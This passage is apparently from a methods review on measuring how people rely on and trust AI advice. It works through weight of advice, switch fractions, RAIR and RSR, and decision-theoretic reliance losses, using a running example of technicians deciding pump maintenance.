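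In the last row, the formula divides by zero, so the weight of advice cannot reflect any confidence the technician gained when the tool agreed with her. In the row above, a 3-day revision produces a weight of advice four times that of the 15-day revision in the top row, only because her first estimate was so close to the advice.

Weight of advice is still useful for telling influence from prior agreement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final prediction can be close to a model's because the person revised her initial prediction a lot or because it was already close. Weight of advice is high in the first case, and low in the second if she barely changed her prediction.

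Researchers also have to decide how to handle values below 0 or above 1. In *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), participants estimated the monthly payment needed to reach a financial goal and then saw the average of 20 answers from a GPT model. The researchers replaced values outside the range with the nearest limit, a common practice called winsorising. This would turn −0.2 into 0, so a technician who moved away from advice she found absurd would look like one who had ignored it. The formula in the appendix by Raees and Papangelis uses absolute values, which hide the direction of the change. It also inverts the fraction, so it would turn 0.75 into 1.33.

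The method of averaging can matter even more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants from a university course played city managers who had to forecast, for instance, the number of applications to a grant programme. They saw advice labelled as coming from an enterprise AI run by the city, a personal AI or a human expert, although the researchers had set all the numbers in advance. They then summarised the same revisions in two ways:

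| Advice label | Single weight fitted to all rounds | Average of individual weights of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks highest by one method and lowest by the other. Rounds count more towards the fitted weight when the advice was far from the initial forecast. If someone moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 units away, and 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away, their average weight is 0.5 but their fitted weight is 0.79.

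Neither ranking is reliable, because the intervals around the fitted weights overlap heavily and the differences between the averages could easily be due to chance. A team that chose its method after seeing the results could have reported either ranking, so researchers should choose their method before they see the results.

### Five reasons for the same log entry

Suppose a log shows only that the tool recommended maintenance and that the technician carried it out. There are at least five possible reasons.

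She may trust the tool, meaning she expects it to be right and follows its recommendation knowing that she will lose a day of pumping if it is wrong. Or she may have reached the same conclusion from the bearing temperature before she read the recommendation, in which case her decision matches it but doesn't rely on it.

Or she may be obeying a rule to follow the tool unless a supervisor approves an exception. Benk and colleagues discuss such "reliance without trust", in which people rely on a system they trust very little or not at all. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that trust can explain why operators depend on automation only if the operators have a clear choice and depending on it carries some risk. A technician who would be disciplined for not following the tool has little choice.

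A participant may rely on an AI without trusting it because she lacks the time or skill to do anything else. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) lists workload, time constraints, effort, perceived risk and self-confidence as influences on reliance besides trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results* says a hard task can lead people to defer to automation even when they would judge better alone.

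Finally, she may have measured the vibration with a handheld meter, found it too high, and acted on that reading.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need more than the log:

| Reason | What the data would need to contain |
|---|---|
| Trust | A trust rating from before the decision, a free choice with something to lose, and evidence that people follow the advice more when their ratings are higher |
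| Coincidence | Her decision before she saw the advice, or the decisions of similar people who never saw it |
| Obedience | The rule in force, and her decisions when she is free to refuse |
| Lack of time or skill | Her decisions with more time or training, and any failed attempts to do something else |
| Checking | What she checked and when, what she found, and what she decided when it contradicted the tool |

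Trust is the hardest of these reasons to identify because no behaviour is unique to it. The reasons can also combine, since a technician may follow the advice both because they are in a hurry and because they trust the tool. An experiment can vary one condition at a time, for example by giving half the technicians an extra ten minutes. If that half follows the advice much less often than the others, lack of time was part of the reason.

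*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows how time pressure can look like a loss of interest. In some rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code before a time limit. With ten-character codes, they obtained the advice in 29.7% of rounds when they had ten seconds and 19.6% when they had eight. The researchers also logged attempts, which hardly changed (42.8% and 42.0%), but more of them ran out of time under the shorter limit. The rounds came in a fixed order and used different tasks, so the shorter limit may not be the only cause of the drop.

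Participants also differed widely in how often they obtained the advice. With four-character codes, they obtained it in about half of the rounds overall, but only 12 people obtained it in exactly one of their two rounds. Another 28 never obtained it, and 29 obtained it both times.

### What has to be at stake

Jacovi and Miller argue that researchers should establish that there is a risk before they look for trust, in addition to ruling out the other reasons for reliance. They accept that an easy task can require trust if a mistake would be serious.

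This argument rules out many experiments, but low-stakes results can still measure part of trust. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) describes a survey that divides trust into vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude. A student who judges pictures of pumps may have positive expectations of the tool, even if she is not vulnerable to its mistakes. Her behaviour can therefore show how good she thinks the tool is, but not whether she would rely on it if a mistake could damage a real pump.

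Stakes also affect how much effort people put in. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer is clearly worth the effort, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they judge the sentiment of a tweet. In a low-stakes experiment, people may accept advice simply to save work. Researchers can test this by varying the reward for a correct answer while keeping the tool the same.

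### Does checking show trust or distrust?

Suppose the technician checks the pump with her meter before she follows the recommendation. On one view, she does not trust the tool. Jacovi and Miller hold that people show distrust by trying to reduce the risk, as she does by taking a meter reading. They also compare an expert who inspects a model's reasoning to a teacher who evaluates students. The expert can find out whether the model is trustworthy without being vulnerable to it.

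*How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, treats reduced monitoring as a form of reliance that likely follows from trust. A questionnaire reproduced in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* similarly asks how strongly respondents trust a teammate to do a search-and-rescue task "without being monitored".

The opposing view is that people can trust a tool and still check it. The same supplement quotes Mayer and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. By this definition, the technician can own a meter and still trust the tool. But the definition concerns only the ability to monitor, so it does not settle whether using the meter shows a lack of trust.

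A better argument is that a check rarely covers everything. She can use the meter to confirm that the vibration is high, but not to find out whether the bearing will last until the next shutdown. If she accepts the tool's forecast for the bearing, she is trusting that claim even though she verified the one about vibration. Jacovi and Miller's own account allows for this, since they hold that people trust a model to do something specific.

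The check may also miss errors. Suppose the tool is wrong about 1 pump in 20, the meter exposes four out of five of these errors, and the technician follows every recommendation that passes the check. She will still act on a wrong recommendation for about 1 pump in 100. Whether her reliance counts as trust depends on whether she knows about the remaining risk and accepts it.

Some people check because they have to. If a plant requires a second reading whether the first came from software, a gauge or a colleague, researchers can't infer a technician's attitude from the checking. This is a particular problem for "trust but verify" studies of nuclear maintenance, where checking is part of the job.

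If a technician checks the tool's recommendation and then follows it, that alone is not evidence of trust or distrust. Researchers can learn more by comparing how often she checks the tool with how often she checks a colleague who gives the same advice, or by seeing whether she checks less after 50 correct recommendations. If she does check less, growing trust is a plausible reason, but so is boredom. Researchers could also make the check slower or more expensive to see how much time or money she is willing to give up for it.

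### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

In a sequential protocol, the technician decides once before she sees the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then calculate agreement, switching and weight of advice, and identify the cases in which she had already reached the tool's answer on her own. A concurrent protocol gives them only her final decision, so agreement is the only one of these measures they can calculate.

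Researchers can still estimate the average influence of the advice if they randomly assign some people to work without it. Suppose 50% of technicians without advice choose maintenance for a pump, compared with 80% of those whom the system advises to do so. The advice raised the share by 30 percentage points, but the researchers cannot tell which technicians it influenced.

A sequential protocol provides more information but changes the task. The technician has to think about the pump before she enters "delay", and she then has an answer to defend. Some designers deliberately ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques for making people think before they accept a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. The technician may therefore show better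 judgement in an experiment with a sequential protocol than with her everyday screen, which shows the recommendation from the start.

Errors in a first answer can also persist in the final one. In some rounds of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the researchers gave the two AI recommendations equal and opposite errors, so their average was exactly right. Participants did not know this, and their final forecasts were still wrong by an average of 24.9 units on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

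Using the weights participants had given each source in earlier rounds, the researchers calculated that errors in the initial forecasts contributed about 21 units to the total error and unequal weighting of the two recommendations about 5. These contributions can offset each other, so they do not add up to the total. The figures illustrate how much of the first answer people keep, but don't show that entering it made them keep it, since they might also have stuck to an estimate they had only formed in their heads. To isolate the effect of entering a first answer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the two protocols and compare their final decisions on the same cases.

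If only the final answer earns points, participants can enter anything as their first answer and wait for the advice, which makes the switch fraction and weight of advice meaningless. The city-manager game avoided this by basing 25% of each round's score on the initial forecast.

Researchers should also be careful about attributing every improvement to the advice. In the game's first eight rounds, the average error fell from 69.4 before the advice to 45.6 after it. But no group revised its forecasts without advice, so it is unclear how much people would have improved just by thinking again.

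### What people open, where they look and how long they take

Process measures record what happens between the recommendation and the decision. Software can log which readings the technician opens, an eye tracker can follow her gaze, and a timer can measure how long she takes to respond. These records can show that she checked something, but her reason remains unclear.

A worker who opens a pump's vibration history after the tool makes a recommendation may doubt the recommendation, or she may always open the history. If she does not open it, she may trust the tool, or she may have looked at the same graph an hour earlier. To distinguish these explanations, the log would have to cover her whole shift, not just the seconds after the recommendation.

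An eye tracker records where a participant looks but not what she understands. If she spends ten seconds on the explanation, she may be evaluating it carefully or struggling with a badly written sentence. Looking less at other information is also ambiguous. *How Can I Trust You?* discusses drivers whose automation can steer, control the car's speed and monitor its surroundings. A driver who watches the road less may trust the automation, but she may also just be using it as its designers intended.

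A fast response doesn't necessarily show trust either. A technician who accepts a recommendation about a pump after two seconds may trust the tool, but the case may also be obvious, or her shift may be about to end. Researchers can also time her on similar pumps without advice. If she takes 40 seconds without advice and two seconds with it, she has probably stopped assessing the pumps independently, but the researchers still don't know why.

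Planted errors make these records easier to interpret. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining planted errors with records of whether people verify advice. Suppose the tool recommends maintenance on a pump whose vibration history is clearly normal. If the technician opens the history and rejects the recommendation, she has probably used what she saw. If she accepts it anyway, opening the history was not an effective check.

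### Why ratings and behaviour can diverge

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it. On average, the correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that people's trust in an automated system may not predict whether they notice its failures, and that a change in the system's reliability may not change either their trust in it or their dependence on it.

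Trust ratings and switch fractions can disagree even when both are accurate, because trust is only one cause of behaviour. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists other causes, including the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience with the automation. An expert on bearings may trust the tool but rarely need it, while a new hire may doubt it but follow it because she has nothing better to go on. The expert will then have the higher trust rating and the new hire the higher switch fraction.

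Task difficulty can affect a person's trust and reliance in opposite ways. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that people may depend more on automation when a diagnosis is hard. But automation also makes more errors on hard cases, and people who notice these errors may trust it less. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, however, cites evidence that trust rises with difficulty. The findings probably differ because the effect on trust depends on how visible the errors are.

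Another reason is that a correlation across people can differ from the correlation within each person. Suppose two technicians rate their trust and use the tool in two different months:

| Technician | Month | Trust rating | Advice followed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | January | 5 | 20% |
| Expert | February | 6 | 30% |
| New hire | January | 3 | 70% |
| New hire | February | 4 | 80% |

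Each technician follows the advice more when she trusts the tool more. But comparing the two technicians suggests the opposite, because the expert trusts the tool more and needs less help. An experiment that measures each person once can't detect how a person's reliance changes with her trust, which is usually what a designer needs to know to predict the effect of increasing trust.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes a design that measures trust and dependence as the automation becomes more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. The researchers predicted that trust would fall in both groups, since people who start with unreliable automation may never come to trust it. Dependence should also fall in both groups if it follows trust, but should rise in the group with the improving automation if it follows reliability.

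A correlation with trust will also be low if behaviour hardly varies, as when a tool is so good, or a rule so strict, that everybody follows 19 of 20 recommendations. A small number of disagreements also makes the switch fraction noisy. With only 8, one extra switch raises it by 12.5 percentage points.

### When the advice is text

All these measures assume that researchers can identify the advice and compare it with a decision, which is much harder when the advice comes from a language model. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied reliance measures on classification tasks with fixed answers, and have done little work on measures for generative AI. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the few studies of reliance on language models have mostly asked people to judge whether factual statements are true or false. Agreement and switching still work as measures for such judgements,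 but most people don't use chatbots to make them.

A language model may give arguments for both options, decline to recommend either, or recommend one with more or less confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user has relied on the model if she accepts its argument but not its recommendation. The agreement fraction would count this as no reliance, although the argument may have changed how she thinks about the problem.

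Suppose the technician drafts a work order that says the bearing is worn, and then asks a chatbot about the pump. The chatbot replies that the bearing is worn, the shaft is misaligned, the seals should be checked, and the maintenance should be done within ten days. She adds the misalignment and the seals to her final work order but leaves out the deadline, so she has adopted two of the three claims that were new to her. For a plant manager, the deadline may matter more than the other two together, so counting claims is not enough.

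Researchers can also compare the texts automatically. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest normalised edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. They apply it to the user's draft and final text, but researchers can also use it to compare the final text with the model's. Suppose the model writes "Replace the bearing before the next planned shutdown" and the technician changes "before" to "after". Her edit reverses the advice, but the distance is only 0.125 because she changed one word out of eight.

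Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measures of semantic similarity, which estimate how close two texts are in meaning. With these, "change that bearing now, don't wait for the outage" can score as close to the model's advice despite the different wording. But two sentences about the same subject may also score as nearly the same when one has "before" and the other has "after", so somebody still has to read the passages on which the decision depends.

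Long conversations are also a problem because there may be no single moment when the technician accepts or rejects anything. If the chatbot mentions bearing wear in its first reply, she may then ask only about bearings and never about the seals. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking influence turn by turn to detect such effects. Researchers could ask her to write down her diagnosis before the conversation and update it after each reply. This would resemble a sequential protocol, but it would also make her think harder about each reply than she normally would.

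They can also record whether the technician opens the model's sources and what follow-up questions she asks. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that heavy reliance with little verification may signal over-reliance even when the usual measures show no problem. However, the log will miss some verification. If she walks over to the pump and feels the bearing housing, the log will show only a long pause.

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance outside the laboratory, in 1,339 reports from a database of AI incidents. They had three language models label each report and counted an incident only if all three agreed. Such reports can show that over-reliance causes harm but not how common it is, because nobody files a report when someone follows unchecked advice that turns out to be right.

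For tasks without a correct answer, such as career advice, the paper proposes judging reliance by its outcome, sometimes days or weeks later. This may help evaluate the advice, but researchers would still need to record whether the person used it, since the technician's pump could survive the month because she followed the chatbot or because she ignored it.

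## Judging whether reliance was appropriate

A switch fraction of 75% measures how often the technician switched from her own answer to the tool's, but not whether she should have. Her initial decision, the tool's advice and her final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations.

### Eight combinations, three sets of labels

Raees and Papangelis found three views of these combinations in the literature, and each view labels them differently:

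| Initial decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
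| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view uses only the advice and the final decision, so researchers can apply it even when they have no initial decisions. It counts every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so the share of appropriate decisions equals the accuracy of the technician's final decisions. But in the top row, the technician's initial decision and the tool's advice were both wrong. This counts as over-reliance under the traditional view, although the tool may not have changed the technician's decision.

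In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the appropriateness view to fix this. They count only the four rows in which either the technician or the tool, but not both, was right at first. If she and the tool agree and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that abandoning an answer she shared with the tool counts as reliance.

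The dominance view comes from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. They study technological dominance, the influence an AI system can have on human judgement. They call its harmful form automation bias and its helpful form algorithm appreciation. In their labels, "beneficial" and "detrimental" describe the final answer, while the rest of each label describes what the person did. "Over-reliance" means switching to the tool's answer, even when the switch corrects a mistake, so a reader who sees "beneficial over-reliance" without the table will probably misunderstand it.

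One advantage of the dominance view is that it includes cases in which the person and the tool agree. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as a change in a person's decision or in how she feels about it, including her confidence. By this definition, a tool can influence the technician just by agreeing with her, which the appropriateness view does not account for.

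Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably and was highest for X-rays. The agreement rates alone would not have shown that clinicians who read MRI scans were strongly biased towards their own first answers, which limited how much the AI could help them.

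All three views assume that advice is either right or wrong, which is often untrue of a chatbot's reply. Raees and Papangelis also mention an extension by Morrison and colleagues that records whether the explanation was correct, since a tool can give the right recommendation and explain it wrongly.

### Two operators and 100 pumps

The appropriateness view provides two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

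RAIR = cases first wrong, correctly advised and finally right / all cases first wrong and correctly advised

RSR = cases first right, wrongly advised and finally right / all cases first right and wrongly advised

RAIR is the share of correctable mistakes that the advice did correct. RSR is the share of correct answers that survived wrong advice.

Imagine two operators who separately decide which of the same 100 pumps need maintenance. The tool is right about 80 pumps and wrong about the other 20. Before seeing its advice, each operator is right about 60 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so each would be right about 70 pumps without the tool.

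With only two possible answers, an operator disagrees with the tool exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens for 30 pumps. Following the advice would correct a mistake for 20 of these and cause one for the other 10. For simplicity, the example assumes that neither operator ever changes an answer that matches the tool's.

Operator A always follows the tool. Operator B switches in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice would help and does not switch in 7 of the 10 where it would harm. B therefore judges 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 pumps correctly.

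| Measure | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| RAIR | 20 / 20 = 1 | 12 / 20 = 0.6 |
| RSR | 0 / 10 = 0 | 7 / 10 = 0.7 |
| Traditional over-reliance | 20 of 20 wrong recommendations | 13 of 20 wrong recommendations |
| Traditional under-reliance | 0 of 80 correct recommendations | 8 of 80 correct recommendations |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 20 / 30 = 67% | 19 / 30 = 63% |

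The two operators are almost equally accurate. But A approves every recommendation, so A adds nothing to the tool and the plant could replace A with a script. B catches seven of the tool's errors but also rejects eight correct recommendations.

B's traditional over-reliance is 65% (13 of 20), which greatly overstates the tool's effect on B. Ten of those 13 wrong answers were B's own first answers, and the tool misled B only three times.

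The term "over-reliance" can refer to different measures. The traditional view gives B 13 of 20, or 65%. Counting only the correct first answers that B gave up after wrong advice gives 3 of 10, or 30%, which is 1 minus RSR. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same three cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10%. Papers should therefore print the formula beside the result.

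The last row of the table shows the accuracy of final decisions in cases where the technician and the tool initially disagreed, a measure that appears in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). A scores slightly higher than B because the tool is right in most disagreements. The measure is more useful when there are more than two possible answers, because the technician and the tool can then disagree and both be wrong. For example, the technician might choose the seal and the tool the shaft when the bearing is at fault. RAIR and RSR leave out such cases, but this measure includes them.

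### Reading RAIR and RSR together

Neither number means much alone. A has a perfect RAIR, and an operator who never listened to the tool would have a perfect RSR.

RAIR is how often a person switches when the advice is right, and 1 − RSR is how often she switches when it is wrong. If switching has nothing to do with whether the advice is right, these two rates are equal, so RAIR and RSR add up to 1. This is the case for A, who switches at every disagreement, and for an operator who tosses a coin each time and switches in about half of them. B switches in 60% of disagreements when the advice is right and in 30% when it is wrong, so B's RAIR and RSR add up to 1.3, which shows some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

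In the experiment that introduced the measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The group that saw advice without explanations had an RSR of 71.9% and a RAIR of 29.6%, which add up to only 1.01. People switched after 29.6% of the correct recommendations and 28.1% of the wrong ones, so they seem to have been reluctant to switch whatever the quality of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

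The sum also helps with comparisons between groups. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than people who saw feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no examples. This would happen if examples simply made people follow the AI more. More able participants, by contrast, had both a higher RAIR and a higher RSR on complex cases than on simple ones. Switching more often could not have produced this pattern, because it raises RAIR and lowers RSR.

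To test directly whether an interface helps people tell good advice from bad, researchers can check whether it changes how often people follow correct advice by more than it changes how often they follow wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made this comparison for explanations and found that people became no better at telling good advice from bad.

Researchers also need to decide how high RAIR and RSR must be before they call reliance appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues regard a score of 1 on both as a theoretical goal that people are unlikely to reach. They define reliance as appropriate if the person with the tool performs better than either the person or the tool alone. Operator A only matches the tool's 80 correct answers and B gets 79, so neither relied on the tool appropriately by this definition. The people who judged hotel reviews didn't either, because advice did not make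 them significantly more accurate than they had been alone.

Under this definition, a small difference in accuracy can change the result. With two more correct decisions, B would have 81 and would pass, although B's judgement would hardly be different. Reporting the accuracy of the person, the tool and the two together is more informative than reporting whether they passed.

### What studies report

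The 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed split evenly between the older and newer views. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Considering that the appropriateness view dates only from 2023, researchers have taken it up quickly. The review also counted how many experiments used each measure:

| Measure | Experiments out of 22 |
|---|---|
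| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 in the main text, 7 in the appendix |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

The most common measure therefore can't distinguish A from B. One experiment reported RAIR without RSR, which would give A a perfect score. Experiments also measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis warn that researchers tend to neglect under-reliance. A team that measured only over-reliance would probably judge an interface safest when users ignored all its advice.

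From 729 search results, the review kept only peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance through behaviour. It excluded experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, so experiments across the field probably measure appropriate reliance less often than the table suggests.

### When mistakes have different costs

So far, each mistake has counted the same, but at a plant their costs can differ widely.

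If every wrong recommendation is a "delay" for a pump that needs maintenance, accepting one costs 10. If every correct recommendation that an operator rejects is also a "delay", each rejection causes a needless repair and costs 1. Operator A accepts 20 wrong recommendations and loses 200. Operator B accepts 13 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 correct ones, and loses 130 + 8 = 138. The operators' accuracy differs by one percentage point, but A's mistakes cost about 45% more than B's.

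An operator who ignored the tool would have done better than either, making 10 wrong delays and 20 needless repairs for a loss of 100 + 20 = 120. Compared with that operator, B saved 1 on each of 12 good switches and lost 10 on each of three bad ones. Using the tool raised B's accuracy from 70% to 79% but increased the plant's loss by 18.

RAIR and RSR cannot show this, because neither includes costs. If the tool recommends delaying and has a probability *p* of being right, delaying costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average and maintenance costs 1 × *p*. Delaying therefore costs less only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. The tool was right in only 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%, so an operator who had no way of telling these pumps apart should have kept to maintenance every time.

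### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to measure reliance that accounts for the consequences of errors. They use decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information. They then ask why the real person did worse.

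They first define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. B switched in 15 of 30 disagreements, so B's reliance level is 50%.

The baseline is the better result of two fixed policies: always using the person's first answer or always using the AI's. The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the details of the case, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person with the AI could improve results.

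Finally, they consider an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but may choose the cases. This splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal result at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (ideal result at the person's reliance level − person's result) / (benchmark − baseline)

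Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If the readings on the screen are good enough, an ideal decision-maker can tell who is right in every disagreement about the 100 pumps. She would switch to the tool's answer in the 20 cases where the tool is right and keep the operator's answer in the other 10. With the 60 pumps that both got right, that gives 90 correct answers. She would get the remaining 10 wrong because the operator and the tool were both wrong about them, and she may only choose between their answers. If she had to switch exactly 15 times, as B did, she would switch only where the tool is right and get 60 + 15 + 10 = 85 correct.

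| | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 (always the tool's answer) | 120 (always the operator's first answer) |
| Benchmark | 90 | 100 |
| Ideal result with 15 switches | 85 | 105 |
| Operator B | 79 | 138 |
| Reliance loss | 5 / 10 = 0.5 | 5 / 20 = 0.25 |
| Discrimination loss | 6 / 10 = 0.6 | 33 / 20 = 1.65 |

B's losses add up to more than 1 in both columns because B did worse than the baseline. When only correct decisions count, the two losses are about equal. When costs are counted too, nearly all of B's loss comes from switching for the wrong pumps, so the plant should help B recognise bad recommendations before addressing how often B follows the tool. By contrast, A's only problem is following the tool too often, with a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0 in the first column.

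The calculation also resolves a contradiction. B did better than the operator alone but worse than the tool alone, which suggests that B should have followed the tool more. But B accepted 65% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 10% of the correct ones, which on the traditional measures suggests that B should have followed it less. By Guo and colleagues' calculation, B under-relied on the tool, with a reliance level of 50% compared with an ideal of 67%. They point out that the same contradiction has appeared in published experiments.

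They reanalysed three earlier experiments to show what the method adds. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Following the AI on the wrong questions reduced it far more.

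In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have gained from considering the participants' answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Lai and Tan could have discovered this before recruiting the full sample by calculating the baseline and benchmark from a pilot study.

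In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made a prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in performance. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Having people predict first may therefore improve how often they follow the AI without improving their choice of when to follow it.

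The benchmark is the weak point of this method, because researchers rarely know how much an ideal decision-maker could have learned from the information on the screen. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, calculating the benchmark directly from the results assumes that the ideal decision-maker knew the answers. The benchmark in the pump example is calculated this way. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and find the best choice for each group. Their conclusions about the three experiments held with both methods.

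The difference can be large. If nothing on the screen told the 30 disputed pumps apart, an ideal decision-maker who cared only about accuracy would follow the tool every time and get 80 right. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, so calculating either loss would mean dividing by zero. B could not be blamed for failing to distinguish between the disputed pumps, because the screen gave no way to do so.

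The method has other limits. It allows only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't cover numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value in between. Discrimination loss may arise because a person misjudges the tool's chances of being right or their own, and these two causes call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues also admit that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

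### Good decisions with bad outcomes

RAIR and RSR score a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair. A technician may know that a tool is right for 95% of pumps of a certain type, while she is right for about 60%. If all mistakes are equally serious and nothing on the screen helps her tell when the tool is wrong, she should follow it every time. Her RSR will then be 0, the worst possible score, even though no other policy would give her better results.

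Guo and colleagues discuss Fok and Weld's distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance, which captures this objection. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better, given what was known at the time. The ideal decision-maker is a way of calculating strategy-graded reliance.

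An RSR of 0 is thus a failure only if the person could have detected the errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which do not. They argue that if a tool makes only random errors, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. RAIR and RSR are designed for tools that make a fair number of systematic errors, such as one that regularly misses leaking seals.

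The objection matters less when researchers compare two interfaces. If they assign people to the interfaces at random and use the same cases, undetectable errors lower RSR in both groups, and a difference between the groups is still informative. The objection matters much more if a manager uses RSR to assess one technician, or if a regulator demands an RSR of 0.9 for a tool whose errors nobody can detect.

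A high chance that the tool is right doesn't fully justify relying on it either. If the technician could have opened the vibration history in five seconds and it showed a failing bearing, she should have looked. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers define over-reliance either as adopting a wrong output or as delegating to a system when that is undesirable. By the second definition, a technician who approves 20 recommendations without reading them may be over-relying even if all 20 turn out to be right, and outcome measures would not detect this.

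### Calibrated trust and its limits

Researchers can also ask whether trust, as an attitude, is appropriate. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. To test this, researchers have to express trust and the automation's ability in the same unit, which a questionnaire score doesn't allow.

Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements about trust from 1 to 7, and the group without explanations averaged 4.45. The AI classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but only half of the reviews that participants saw, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations. Nobody can say whether 4.45 is too high or too low for either level of accuracy. Participants also had little chance to calibrate their trust, since they got no accuracy figure and no feedback after two practice reviews.

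It is more useful to ask the technician how many of the next 20 recommendations she expects to be right. If the tool is right 80% of the time and she answers 16, her expectation is calibrated. Her answer captures only part of trust, but researchers can check it against the tool's actual accuracy.

Even then, overall accuracy may be the wrong figure to match. In the example of the 100 pumps, the tool is right about 80% of all pumps but only 67% of those on which the operator disagrees with it. An operator who correctly expects 80% overall and applies that figure to each disagreement will trust the tool too much when she has to choose between its judgment and her own.

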